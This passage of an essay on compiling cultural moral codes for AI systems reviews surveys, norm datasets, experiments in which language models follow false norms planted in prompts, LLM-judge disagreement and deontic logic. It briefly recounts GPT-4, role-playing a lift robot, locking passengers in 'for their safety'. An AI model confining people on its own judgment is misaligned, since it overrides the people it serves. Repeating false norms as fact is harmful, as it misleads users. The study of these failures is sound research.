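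The participants are also unrepresentative. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students, and the mean age was 28. Suppose a sample has 70 students, who all rate a behaviour +1.5, and 30 other people, who all rate it −1.5. The average is +0.6, so the behaviour appears acceptable. If students make up only a tenth of the population, and everyone else agrees with the 30, the population's average is −1.2.

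Eriksson and colleagues offer two reasons to trust the averages anyway. The first is that averages for the full samples were almost identical to those for the students alone, with a correlation of .98 across societies. But students made up most of the full samples, so the two sets were bound to be similar. Comparing students with everyone else would have been a better test. The second, stronger reason is that the survey's averages for three broader values correlated with results from nationally representative surveys, at .73 for freedom of choice, .74 for gender equality and .85 for belief in God. The samples therefore capture much of how societies differ on those values, but whether the same is true for flirting or talking remains untested.

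### What an average hides

Even a perfectly representative average can mislead. Suppose people in two societies rate flirting at work. In the first, half choose −0.5 and half choose +0.5, so nobody feels strongly about it. In the second, half choose −2.5 and half choose +2.5. Both averages are 0, so a code based on them would contain the same entry for both societies, even though a newcomer who flirts has little to worry about in the first and will offend half her colleagues in the second.

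Taras and colleagues found that about 80% of the variation in work-related values lies within countries, which gives a rough idea of how much an average leaves out. Suppose ratings of a norm split the same way and follow a bell curve, and two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of all the country averages. A random person from the more approving country would then approve more than a random person from the other only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For countries twice as far apart, the figure is 76%. Moral norms may well vary less within countries than work values do, since people enforce norms on one another, but a compiler would have to measure this for each norm.

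People compiling a list of norms could record the spread of opinion along with the average. A system could then report that about half the people in a country find something unacceptable and, if the data allow, that most of those who object are over 50. Someone would still have to tell the system whose view to follow when people in the same office disagree.

### Databases of norms

AI researchers have built much longer lists than any survey by having people write norms down or by extracting them from existing text. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from 2020, contains about 292,000 "rules of thumb" that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The labels on each rule include how good or bad the act is, how much pressure people feel to conform, whether the act is legal and how many people would probably agree. NormBank, from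 2023, has about 155,000 norms. It attaches each one to a setting such as a restaurant, to roles such as waiter and customer, and to further conditions such as age or country. A small change in these conditions can reverse the judgement.

The fields in NormBank come close to tying each norm to its context, as Malle and colleagues wanted. The labels in Social Chemistry 101 include an estimate of agreement, which a survey average leaves out. But the estimate is one crowdworker's guess about what other people think, not a poll result. The length of these lists is also a poor guide to how well they cover any one society. Delphi was trained on a longer list than either and still got Indian table manners wrong.

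The Cultural Atlas is organised by country, so it comes closer to what a code needs. But its entries are profiles for outsiders, and one like Scroope's naturally concentrates on what would surprise or embarrass an Australian visitor. It can leave out norms that Thais and Australians share, and a plain statement is more useful to a traveller than an account of disputes among Thais. A language model extracted Arif and colleagues' record about criticism from such a profile, so the record is two steps removed from anyone in Thailand. It also has the word "generally" where a survey would have a figure.

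The records would be more useful to a code's compilers if they stated who supplied each norm, when, and how many people in the society were asked. They could also note whether the norm came from a stated rule, observed practice or a dispute. One database could then hold all the Zulu entries about the goat and the chickens without contradiction, and a system could tell a user which kind of evidence it was relying on.

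### Asking a language model for the list

All of this takes years of work. Querying a language model would be easier if it already contained the norms, and there is some evidence that it might. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of everyday norms in the United States in which language models estimated the norms more accurately than most human participants did. They asked whether models could also estimate how norms differ between societies.

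The researchers asked four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate how people in a given society would rate each scenario on average. Each model answered five times for every combination of society and scenario. The researchers explored the GPT-5 results first. Before testing the other three models, they publicly registered two predictions, one of which was that the models would underestimate the differences between societies.

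A model can be wrong about how much societies differ and, independently, about which ones score higher. Suppose the true averages for a scenario in three societies are −1, 0 and +1. A model that answers −0.4, 0 and +0.4 has the societies in the right order but makes them too similar. If it answers +1, −1 and 0 instead, the amount of variation is right but the order is wrong. Eriksson and colleagues measured the amount of variation by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, so 1 would be correct. They measured how well the pattern matched by correlating the estimates with the survey averages.

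| Model | Estimated differences as a share of measured differences | Mean correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 |

Compared with the survey, all four models understated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. Even a correlation of .33 means the estimates account for only about 11% of the variation between societies. Some of the mismatch comes from noise in the survey and in the models' answers, but correcting for it raised the correlations only to between .26 and .40.

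Different prompts did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked the models in the language of the local questionnaire, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the estimated differences between societies grew but stayed smaller than the measured ones. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so the two countries could be compared with the language held constant. None of the models reproduced the difference between them, whether asked in English or Arabic. Asking GPT-5 about university students, to match the samples, raised its mean correlation from .28 to .30 in the societies where this was possible.

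One worry is that a model given no instructions about norms will reproduce those of another society. When no society was mentioned, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Americans' own survey answers ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness to these defaults. So the defaults reflect how the models represent American norms more than the norms Americans reported.

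It isn't clear why the models did so badly. They may lack the information, or they may have it and fail to turn it into numbers. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so general caution about extreme numbers doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without extended reasoning, and developers have since released newer models. The benchmark also has faults, and an unrepresentative sample could make a correct estimate look wrong. But the models failed to distinguish societies so consistently across prompts and companies that it would be reckless to let one write a national code from memory.

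A model that rates laughing as worse at a funeral than at a party can draft the entries that would be much the same in any country. But a local code is meant to record where a society differs, and on those entries the draft would tend towards the norms the model applies to everyone. A reviewer might not notice, because each entry would look sensible. Models are better used to extract norms from interviews or court records, since people can check the result against the source.

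### The norms that are easiest to standardise

The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. The more often participants had called a behaviour vulgar, the more accurate the models were on it, with a correlation of .88 across the 15 behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write about vulgarity more explicitly, so the training text contains more about it. With only 15 behaviours this is tentative, but it fits what other collectors found, who also did best with norms that people put into words.

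Customary law suggests the more general test that a norm is easy to standardise if asking people, watching them and studying their disputes all produce the same entry. The Shona restrictions on marriage come close to passing, since people could state them and hardly anyone broke them. So do many norms about transferring land or cattle. Holleman notes that these transfers often take place in front of family heads or a local authority who can object, so a collector has plenty of clear cases even when no one goes to court. The Tswana norm that the youngest son inherits his mother's homestead is also precise about who gets what.

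Broad ideals are easy to write down but hard to apply. Tswana relatives agree that they should live in harmony even when they are suing one another over cattle. The hardest norms to standardise fall between broad ideals and fixed rules. These norms, such as the Zulu norm about a wife's property, call for a specific act but depend on the people's relationship and history.

Many of the norms that matter most morally are hard to list. Norms against murder or gross cruelty can go into a code without much research, but as Walzer points out, nearly every society has them, so they reveal little about any particular one. Etiquette is local and often precise. A compiler could ask a hundred Thais how to beckon someone and write down "fingers pointing down" with some confidence. If she asked them whether to tell a colleague about the errors in his plan, many would first want to know who the colleague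 was.

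## Whether AI systems follow norms given as rules

Even if the compilers survey enough Thai office workers to write a norm about criticism that most of them accept, an AI system still has to apply it. Researchers usually test this by putting a norm in a language model's prompt and seeing how the answer changes. Their results are more informative about a code that a system consults while it works than about a constitution that shapes a model during training.

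### From a country's name to a rule

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment comparing a stated rule with vaguer kinds of help. It used GPT-4 to turn etiquette norms from 75 countries into 2,633 short stories. In the main example, Sarah eats with her left hand, and the model has to say whether this was socially acceptable. It can answer yes, no or neither, and "neither" is correct if the story has nothing to do with the norm. The story has no stated location, but some prompts added the country, India. Others added the country and a value, "hygiene in dining", and others added the rule itself, to avoid eating with the left hand.

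One of their measures was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the answer "no", precision is the share of the model's "no" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of the stories labelled unacceptable to which it answered "no". The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The final score is the average over the three possible answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and a model that answered "yes" to everything would get about 0.18. GPT-4 scored 0.34 with no added information, 0.39 with the country, 0.52 with the country and a value, and 0.87 with the rule.

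The last step is so large because a model that has the rule only needs to compare the story with a sentence. This is still encouraging for codification, because a model can often apply a norm it would not have come up with. Two graduate students who had the rule agreed with the dataset's answer 96% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score may be inflated because it wrote the stories.

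Some of the mistakes were strange. One rule said to give an odd number of flowers but never 13, yet GPT-3.5 called it unacceptable when Anna brought 11 roses. More worryingly, the five best models were right about only 42% of the "neither" stories on average, even when they had the rule, while people were right about 98%. A system with a long code would have many chances to make this error, because nearly all of its norms are irrelevant to any one situation.

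These models are long out of date, and newer ones do better with a stated norm. But Rao and colleagues gave the models only norms that their source listed as correct, so they could not tell whether a model would apply a false norm just as readily.

### A true norm and its opposite

Arif and colleagues tested this with the 9,261 records that include the colleague's faulty project plan. They used three open models, which anyone can download and inspect: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Each model answered every record several times, with different information in the prompt, such as the country, the recorded norm, or both. One version of the prompt named the country but replaced the recorded norm with its false opposite, for example that Thais generally criticise others directly.

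The models chose between two options in one test and wrote advice freely in the other. Two other language models graded the written advice as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned with the recorded norm, without knowing what the prompt contained. Human annotators gave the same grade as these judges about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of written advice that the judges graded as aligned.

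| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and question only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

All three models achieved over 92% accuracy when given the country and a true norm. When given a false norm, they did worse than with no cultural information. In the two-option test, the false norm reduced accuracy to between 29% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models tended to choose the option the false norm supported.

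Given only the country, the models picked the right option 76% to 87% of the time but wrote aligned advice only 58% to 75% of the time. A multiple-choice test of a care robot's code would therefore probably overstate how well the robot follows the code.

Some prompts gave the record's value, such as avoiding offence to others. In free answers, giving only the value helped no more overall than giving only the country, but giving both helped more than either alone. The value indicated what mattered in the situation but not what to do about it. This supports IEEE's advice to give systems norms instead of values, at least for models of this size.

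### Anglophone defaults

When the prompt didn't mention a place, the models' free-form answers matched the recorded norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

Arif and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the models. They compared each model's internal state, the lists of numbers it computes to represent a prompt, with and without the country's name in the prompt. The more a country's name changed this state, the more it improved the answers. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, which suggests that they were already treating the scene as American. This fits the survey comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, in which models gave similar ratings when no country was named and when the United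 States was named.

How the models represent right and wrong may contribute to the problem. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) used English-speaking participants' descriptions of right and wrong acts to look for a direction in each model's internal state that separated the two. They then measured where the NormAd stories fell along this direction. When behaviour was acceptable in its own country, one version of Llama 2 was more likely to answer "no" if the story fell towards the "wrong" end, with a correlation of about .55. Most of the 12 models tested showed similar patterns, though the Gemma 2 family did not.

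The link was generally stronger in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Ramezani and Xu suggest that this training makes the models' judgements of cultural norms more rigid. When they moved a model's representation of a norm closer to its representation of what is right, its performance improved, so the link is probably not a coincidence. The stories are about matters such as how to hand over flowers. A model that judges them by its general representation of right and wrong is failing to separate manners from morality, a mistake that a person writing down a culture's norms might also make.

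A local code is most useful where it departs from these defaults, and in those cases the wording of the prompt matters. Arif and colleagues studied norms from non-English-speaking countries that contradicted a model's unaided answer. The models followed such a norm 61% to 67% of the time when the prompt gave only the norm, and 88% to 92% when it also named the country. Naming the country apparently makes an unusual norm more credible. A code should therefore specify where each norm applies, even if everyone who uses the system lives there.

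The name had the same effect on a false norm for Llama and Gemma, lowering the share of aligned answers by a further 11 and 9 percentage points respectively. It made no difference for Qwen.

### How a stated norm reaches the answer

A model might follow a false norm in its prompt because it lacks information about the true one, or it might have that information and follow the prompt anyway. Only the first problem calls for giving the model more information about the country.

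To find out, Arif and colleagues blocked the models' attention to the words of the false norm while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and attention is the mechanism in many of them that lets the model use earlier words when it computes later ones. With the norm blocked in every layer, aligned answers rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. The higher figures are almost the same as when the prompt contained no norm, so the blocking seems to have removed the norm's effect and little else.

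They got most of the same effect by blocking only a few layers near the middle, four of Llama's 32 and six of Gemma's 48. Blocking a later group of layers did not have this effect. Qwen's design ruled out this method for most of its layers, so the researchers used another that works on all three models. One layer at a time, they replaced the internal state at the norm's position with an average of the state for the rest of the scene. This showed which layers in each model take in the norm, and they were the same for true norms as for false ones. Nothing in these results suggests that the models have a separate stage for checking a stated norm against what they learned in training.

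On records that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, it gave an aligned answer only 26% of the time once the prompt included the false norm. Blocking the norm raised this to 89%. For Gemma, the figures were 18% and 86%. Blocking the norm helped much less on records the models had answered wrongly from the country alone. The models had thus kept the right answer for most of the records they had answered correctly, and the prompt had overridden it.

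### How accurate a code has to be

If a model follows true and false norms alike, the quality of its answers depends heavily on the quality of the code. A rough calculation shows how much. Let *T* be the share of aligned answers when the norm is true, *F* the share when it is false, and *C* the share when the prompt names only the country. If a fraction *e* of a code's entries are the reverse of the truth, the system will do better with the code than with the country's name as long as:

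e < (T − C) ÷ (T − F)

Using the figures in the table, the limit is 46% for Llama, 39% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. Even a code with a fifth of its norms backwards would improve these models' answers on average. This supports using codes more strongly than one would expect from how badly the models handled false norms.

But the limit falls as models learn more about a country. If a model gave aligned answers 90% of the time when given only the country, and otherwise behaved like Qwen, the code would do more harm than good once more than about one entry in ten was backwards. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the code, but they may cluster in norms about people the compilers didn't ask, and those people would then get worse advice than if there were no code.

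Users would have trouble noticing the errors. Llama restated the false norm as a fact in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%. Nearly all the answers presented the advice as the country's custom, and at most 14% of those that departed from the true norm expressed any doubt. A newcomer to Bangkok who read that Thais give direct criticism would have no reason to suspect that the entry behind the answer was wrong.

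The models' answers depend heavily on how the prompt introduces a norm. Arif and colleagues presented a sample of the false norms in different ways. When they attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, all three models gave aligned answers less than 8% of the time. When they attributed it to hearsay, the figure was 31% for Llama, 45% for Gemma and 86% for Qwen. A sentence in which the user doubted the norm raised the figure further, to 91% for Qwen.

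A code of moral norms closely resembles a guide to local customs, so models are likely to defer to a code when a system cites it. People who compile codes could use this effect by marking weakly supported entries as uncertain. However, the comparison covers only false norms, and the same marking might lead a model to disregard an unexpected but true entry.

Developers can also train a model not to follow false norms. The researchers fine-tuned the three models (trained them further) on examples from 67 of the countries and kept eight for testing. Examples that gave only the country and a good answer taught the models more about the countries but made them even more likely to follow a false norm. Llama's share of aligned answers rose from 59% to 70% when the prompt gave only the country, but fell from 17% to 6% when it included a false norm. Adding examples in which the answer corrects a false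 norm raised the share of aligned answers to prompts with a false norm to between 85% and 92%. The models did equally well on the eight countries they had not seen in training.

This is impressive, but oddly, the trained Llama did better with a false norm in the prompt (85%) than with only the country (70%). A false norm may help because it identifies the question's topic, so the model only has to reverse the norm. A language model wrote all the false norms as opposites, so their wording may also have helped by sharing features that a human compiler's mistakes would lack.

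When the prompt contained a true norm, the training also lowered the models' share of aligned answers, to 5 to 7 percentage points below the untrained level. The newly rejected norms were probably ones the models rated as unlikely, and people write local codes largely to supply such norms. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of her own community. Larger commercial models might handle false norms better without special training, but the experiment didn't include any.

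### One model that states the norm for another

In these experiments, the researchers picked the relevant norm and put it in the prompt. A working system would have to find it among thousands of entries, and the user's question may not make clear which one matters. *NORMCRAFT* gives the example of someone who asks for advice about sunscreen, without mentioning clothes, in a place where people expect modest clothing.

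The paper's proposed solution is to train one model, the generator, to state the norms that apply to a situation. A second model, the responder, then answers the user with those norms in its prompt and needs no training. The generator learned from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. For many of them, another language model wrote three scenes: one before anyone has acted, one in which a person follows the norm, and one in which a person breaks it. The generator had to state the same norm for all three, which teaches it not to assume that whatever people do in a scene is the norm.

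The main test used 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, each with a list of reference norms. Coverage is the share of answers containing at least one claim that matches a reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match a reference norm, averaged across answers. The generator had 9 billion parameters and the responder had 4 billion.

| Help for the responder | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
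|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Keyword search of the training norms | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Search of the training norms by meaning | 49.1 | 27.8 |
| Norms from the untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Norms from the untrained generator, given three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement in coverage came from having a larger model write out the norms first, without any training. Training added 4 percentage points to coverage and 10 to faithfulness. The trained generator improved the SafeWorld answers of all 14 responders tested, generally helping small models most. On a multiple-choice test of social knowledge, the largest responder did slightly worse with the generator than without it.

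Simple retrieval, in which the system looks up the stored norms most similar to the question, did slightly worse than no help. On a second benchmark it cut coverage from 81% to about half. There were only 610 stored norms for 124 places, about five per place, so the search must often have returned a norm for the wrong country or situation. A fuller code, with each entry tied to its context, could do much better. Still, the result shows that a similar-looking norm that doesn't apply can be worse than none, much as the "neither" stories in NormAd suggested.

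A language model graded these answers, so the researchers also asked two people to score 200 answers to 50 of the questions. They confirmed that norms from a generator helped, with coverage rising from 51% without them to 73% with the trained generator. The untrained generator, given three examples, scored slightly higher than the trained one, at 75% to 73% for coverage and 48% to 46% for faithfulness, but with only 50 questions the difference could easily be chance. The human scores therefore support stating the norm in a separate step, but not the special training.

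*NORMCRAFT* also acknowledges that a wrong or overly broad norm from the generator can carry through to the answer, and that the generator gives no measure of its confidence. This is a serious drawback for someone in charge of a code, because the generator produces norms from what it has learned instead of quoting reviewed entries, and models' unaided knowledge of how societies differ is poor. A safer design would use a model to choose among the code's entries, then pass on the reviewed wording.

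### Rules that models read differently

An accurate norm can still produce the wrong behaviour if the model misreads it. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had told GPT-4 about a deadly virus and a lockdown, so when a couple wanted to go to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that confining them any longer might do more harm than good.

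To see how common such differences in reading are, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. Five language models acted as judges and decided whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. The entropy is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. With five judges, one dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

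In a first round with 1,000 conversations, at least one of the five judges disagreed with the others in more than half the cases for 20 of the 56 rules. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of cases. A panel of five would split in about half the cases even if each judge independently gave an unusual verdict only 13% of the time, so verdicts on the 20 rules are less erratic than the frequent splits make them seem. Still, a developer who trains a model on one judge's verdicts would be training it partly on that judge's habits.

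The researchers adapted 12 methods that courts use to read unclear laws, such as sticking narrowly to the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose, and gave them to the judges as instructions. They tested these methods on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The five judges usually agreed more when they were all told to use the same method, and they disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. Agreement on some rules improved under many of the methods, but agreement on the rule about humanity's benefit improved under only a few.

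The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A language model proposed new wordings for another five rules, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. In this experiment, a single model served as all 12 interpreters by following the 12 methods in turn. Average entropy started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 on the same 5,000 conversations. The worst of these rules started at 0.41, the average that would result if one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation.

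One of the new wordings suggests why this worked so well. Under the original rule, an answer had to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new version only forbids an answer to promote or condone them. A cake recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but a strict reader might say that it fails to oppose torture. The change removes this disagreement about the many conversations unrelated to torture. It also weakens the rule, because a neutral answer to someone who defends torture would now comply. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial shift in meaning, but they might have if they had considered that case.

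The norm about criticism would present the same choice. "Do not mention a colleague's errors in front of others" would get more consistent verdicts than "People generally avoid directly criticising others." It would also forbid an old friend's blunt remark in a meeting, though Scroope's account suggests many Thais would accept such a remark. Consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule means what its writers intended, as He et al. recognise. Compilers who rewrite a norm to reduce disagreement between models should therefore ask local people whether they still recognise it.

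### Detecting violations in conversation

Real users seldom ask multiple-choice questions about whether an act is acceptable. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, propose a way to check for broken norms in open conversation. They distinguish norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. The Egyptian norm of leaving a little food on one's plate is of the first kind. A chatbot can't break this norm itself, but it can advise a guest to finish everything. A norm about speaking politely may also apply to the chatbot.

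Few codes would distinguish between how people should treat one another and how an AI system should treat them unless someone asked for it. If a Thai user shows an assistant his faulty project plan, a norm of criticizing indirectly might mean that the assistant should only hint at the errors. Or the norm might apply only between colleagues, and the user may have turned to a machine because he wanted a blunt answer. The compilers would have to ask people what they expect from an AI system as well as what they expect from one another.

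To test a chatbot, a model first writes 40 prompts for each norm, which vary in what the user wants, how the norm comes up and whether the prompt names the country. Some of the prompts are unrelated to the norm and serve as a comparison. The chatbot answers the prompts. A second model then picks out the norms relevant to each prompt, and a model decides whether the answer breaks any of them.

In May and June 2025, Cheng and colleagues tried the method on three commercial models, using norms from NormAd. Naming the country in the prompt helped only Gemini 2 Flash, which broke interpersonal norms in 22% of cases without the country and 16% with it. GPT-4o broke them in 15% of cases either way, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke them in 4% without the country and 7% with it. The models hadn't received the norms, so these figures don't show how well they would follow a written code.

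The rates are uncertain, because the researchers had not validated the models' verdicts with human experts and recorded only one answer to each prompt. An error at the third step would also affect the fourth, since a judge can only find breaches of the norms it was given. A developer could still use the method to check a code, by running it once with the code in the prompt and once without, and having local people review a sample of the verdicts.

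### The list behind the scores

Most of these results depend on the Cultural Atlas, a set of profiles that describe countries to outsiders. NormAd and CultureLens take their norms from it. Cheng and colleagues reuse NormAd's norms, Ramezani and Xu use its stories, and the norms used to train the generator in *NORMCRAFT* come partly from the same dataset. In most of these tests, a high score means that a model agrees with a list of norms, and the accuracy of such lists is in doubt.

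If the Atlas is wrong about Thai offices, CultureLens records a false norm as true. The models would probably still follow it and get full marks, while a model that gave better advice would lose marks. The scores of 93% to 96% are good evidence that these models follow a stated norm, but not that the norm is right. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant cultural narrative in each country.

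They also ran a small check of the answers. Three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, given the country's name and a value. Their majority votes matched the dataset's labels 92% of the time overall, but the South Koreans' votes matched on only 60% of the stories labelled unacceptable. There were only a handful of these stories, and the students may have been more permissive than their parents' generation. A proper test of a Thai code would have many more people, of different ages and ranks, rate a system's advice with and without the code.

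## What a code says when its norms conflict

Suppose again that the Thai colleague's scaffold plan contains errors that could kill someone, and that he will understand only if somebody tells him plainly. The norm against direct criticism then conflicts with the norm that anyone who notices a danger should make it known. A system that only reports norms can accurately state both, but a system that gives advice, or a robot that has to act, needs some way to settle on one act.

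### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its notation, O(A) means that A is obligatory, ¬A means "not A", and A ∧ B means "A and B". Let A be "you criticise the colleague directly", and let B be any statement at all, such as "you give him your car". In standard deontic logic, the two norms lead to an absurd conclusion:

1. O(A), from the norm about dangers.
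2. O(¬A), from the norm against direct criticism.
3. O(A ∧ ¬A), by aggregation: if two things are each obligatory, then doing both is obligatory.
4. A ∧ ¬A entails B, by explosion: a contradiction entails every statement, because there is no possible situation in which the contradiction is true and the statement false.
5. O(B), by inheritance: if something is obligatory and entails something else, then that is obligatory too.

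In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) set out this derivation and call the general result deontic explosion. Since B can be anything, the person has to give the colleague the car and also has to keep it. A shorter derivation uses principle D, under which ¬A is not obligatory if A is. The norm about dangers then implies that O(¬A) is false, while the norm against criticism makes it true, and any statement again follows from the contradiction.

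Few real conflicts have the exact form "do A" and "don't do A". Goble, in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, gives the example of Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon, when she also ought to be at an important committee meeting. Going to the circus means missing the meeting, so by inheritance she ought to miss it, which leads to the same contradiction. Aggregation gives her an obligation to be in both places, but many philosophers hold that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. These principles rule out Ada's situation, although nearly everyone has been in one like it. The survey *Deontic Logic* concludes that the early systems, which ruled conflicts out, are unsuitable for analysing how people reason with norms, and adds that "standard" deontic logic is no longer considered a standard.

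This derivation matters for systems that reason with norms as logical formulas. Engineers might prove that a robot built this way does only what follows from its norms, but if everything followed from them, the proof would rule nothing out. A language model doesn't reason through such derivations, so two conflicting norms in its prompt won't lead it to conclude that everything is obligatory.

### What each repair gives up

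Logicians have tried blocking each of the last three steps. Paraconsistent logics give up explosion. The person would still have an obligation to both criticise the colleague and not criticise him, which nobody can fulfil, but it would not follow that they must give away a car. These logics usually lose the familiar inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" as well.

Giving up aggregation keeps the two obligations separate, so they never form a contradiction. But people routinely combine obligations. If a care robot must give a resident either a bath or a wash every day, and must not bathe him while he has a wound, it should conclude that it must give him a wash on days when he is wounded. Without aggregation, it can't combine the two norms to reach that conclusion.

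If a logic aggregates only obligations that are consistent with each other, a conflict between O(A) and O(¬A) can still make any possible B obligatory. O(A) implies O(A or B) by inheritance, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. "A or B" is consistent with ¬A, so the logic can combine O(A or B) with O(¬A). The result is an obligation to make "A or B" true without doing A, which requires doing B. For some B, the argument has to start from O(¬A) instead. Strasser and colleagues report Goble's finding that many logics with restricted aggregation do not tolerate conflicts well enough.

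Goble's own logics restrict inheritance. O(A) implies further obligations only if A is also permitted, meaning that ¬A isn't obligatory. Nothing permits a person to both do A and not do it, so the derivation stops before it reaches the car. But someone has to add the permissions by hand. Given that a nurse must wash and feed a resident, it doesn't follow that she must feed him until someone adds that doing both is permitted. The logic doesn't cover the reasoning needed to work out which permissions are safe to add. If someone adds one for an obligation that turns out to be in conflict, everything becomes obligatory again.

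Strasser and colleagues propose logics that make these additions automatically. These logics are called adaptive because they apply the standard principles to every obligation unless the premises imply a conflict. If a code contains no conflicts, an adaptive logic gives exactly the same conclusions as the standard one. It also lets us infer from two incompatible obligations that a person ought to fulfil at least one of them, so Ada would have no excuse for staying at home. Logics that restrict aggregation or inheritance, including the adaptive ones, can't keep D as a general principle, since D turns every direct conflict into a contradiction.

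One can also keep all the principles and deny that the conflict is real. Goble discusses using separate symbols for what someone morally ought to do and what she legally ought to do, so that the two can't contradict each other. Another option is Ross's view that the conflicting duties are only prima facie, and that the principles apply to what one ought to do all things considered. Ross's view is probably closest to how people think about such cases, but someone still has to work out which duty takes priority. The repairs stop a conflict from spreading to unrelated matters, but they don't settle whether to criticise the colleague.

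### Ranked norms with exceptions

When two norms conflict, a system needs a priority, a ranking or weight that determines which one gives way. IEEE suggests building some priorities into a system as hierarchies. For example, general prohibitions on harming people would typically override more specific norms against lying.

*Reasons as Defaults*, by the philosopher John Horty, sets out a logic for reasoning with priorities. A default is a rule that holds unless something overrides it, such as "if a colleague makes a mistake, don't criticise him directly." The facts trigger a default when they meet its condition. A triggered default defeats a lower-priority one that supports the opposite conclusion. The logic draws its conclusions from a stable set of defaults, which are all triggered, consistent with one another and undefeated.

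In the scaffold case, the competing default is "if an error is dangerous, make sure the person responsible understands it." If the error is dangerous and this default has the higher priority, it defeats the default against criticism, and the person who noticed the error should speak plainly. If the error is harmless, this default doesn't apply, and the norm against criticism holds as usual. The people writing a code therefore have to decide which norm has priority, but they don't have to list every exception inside each norm, which eases Dancy's problem of where to stop adding conditions.

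When they haven't decided, there are two stable sets, one for speaking and one against. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Reasons as Defaults* describes two ways to derive what someone ought to do. On the first, an act is obligatory if at least one stable set supports it, so the person ought to criticise the colleague and also ought not to. The second is stricter and requires only what all the stable sets support, which here is that the person do one or the other. Each set is consistent, so neither approach leads to deontic explosion. The first approach seems better for a system that reports a society's norms, because it shows the user that there is a conflict, while the stricter one gives her a correct but nearly useless answer.

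Horty also covers reasoning about how strong reasons are. A code could include the default "on a building site, safety has priority over courtesy", which other defaults could override. Some reasons exclude another reason from consideration instead of outweighing it. If the colleague has asked for blunt comments, the norm against criticism arguably no longer counts, and the person who criticises him has nothing to apologise for. If the danger only outweighs that norm, the plain remark may still shame him, and she might owe him a kind word afterwards.

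In *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules*, Cassano, Areces and Castro (2018) add prioritised defaults to standard deontic logic, so engineers don't have to choose between the two traditions. But any fixed ranking is crude. If danger always has priority over embarrassment, the person must speak plainly even when a hint would almost certainly work and the worst outcome is a bruise. Ranking individual norms also leaves open whether several minor norms together can outweigh a major one. Nair and Horty (2014) call this question accrual and treat it separately from priority in *The Logic of Reasons*. IEEE accepts that designers often can't fix priorities in advance, because the priorities depend on the context or on the moral drawbacks and benefits of the case.

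### Suspending norms at a cost

Weights allow finer comparisons than a ranking. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, designed a planner for robots that can't satisfy all their norms and can't be sure what their actions will lead to. Each norm is a formula about what should hold over time, such as "at every moment, no human is injured", and has a weight. At each time step the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost:

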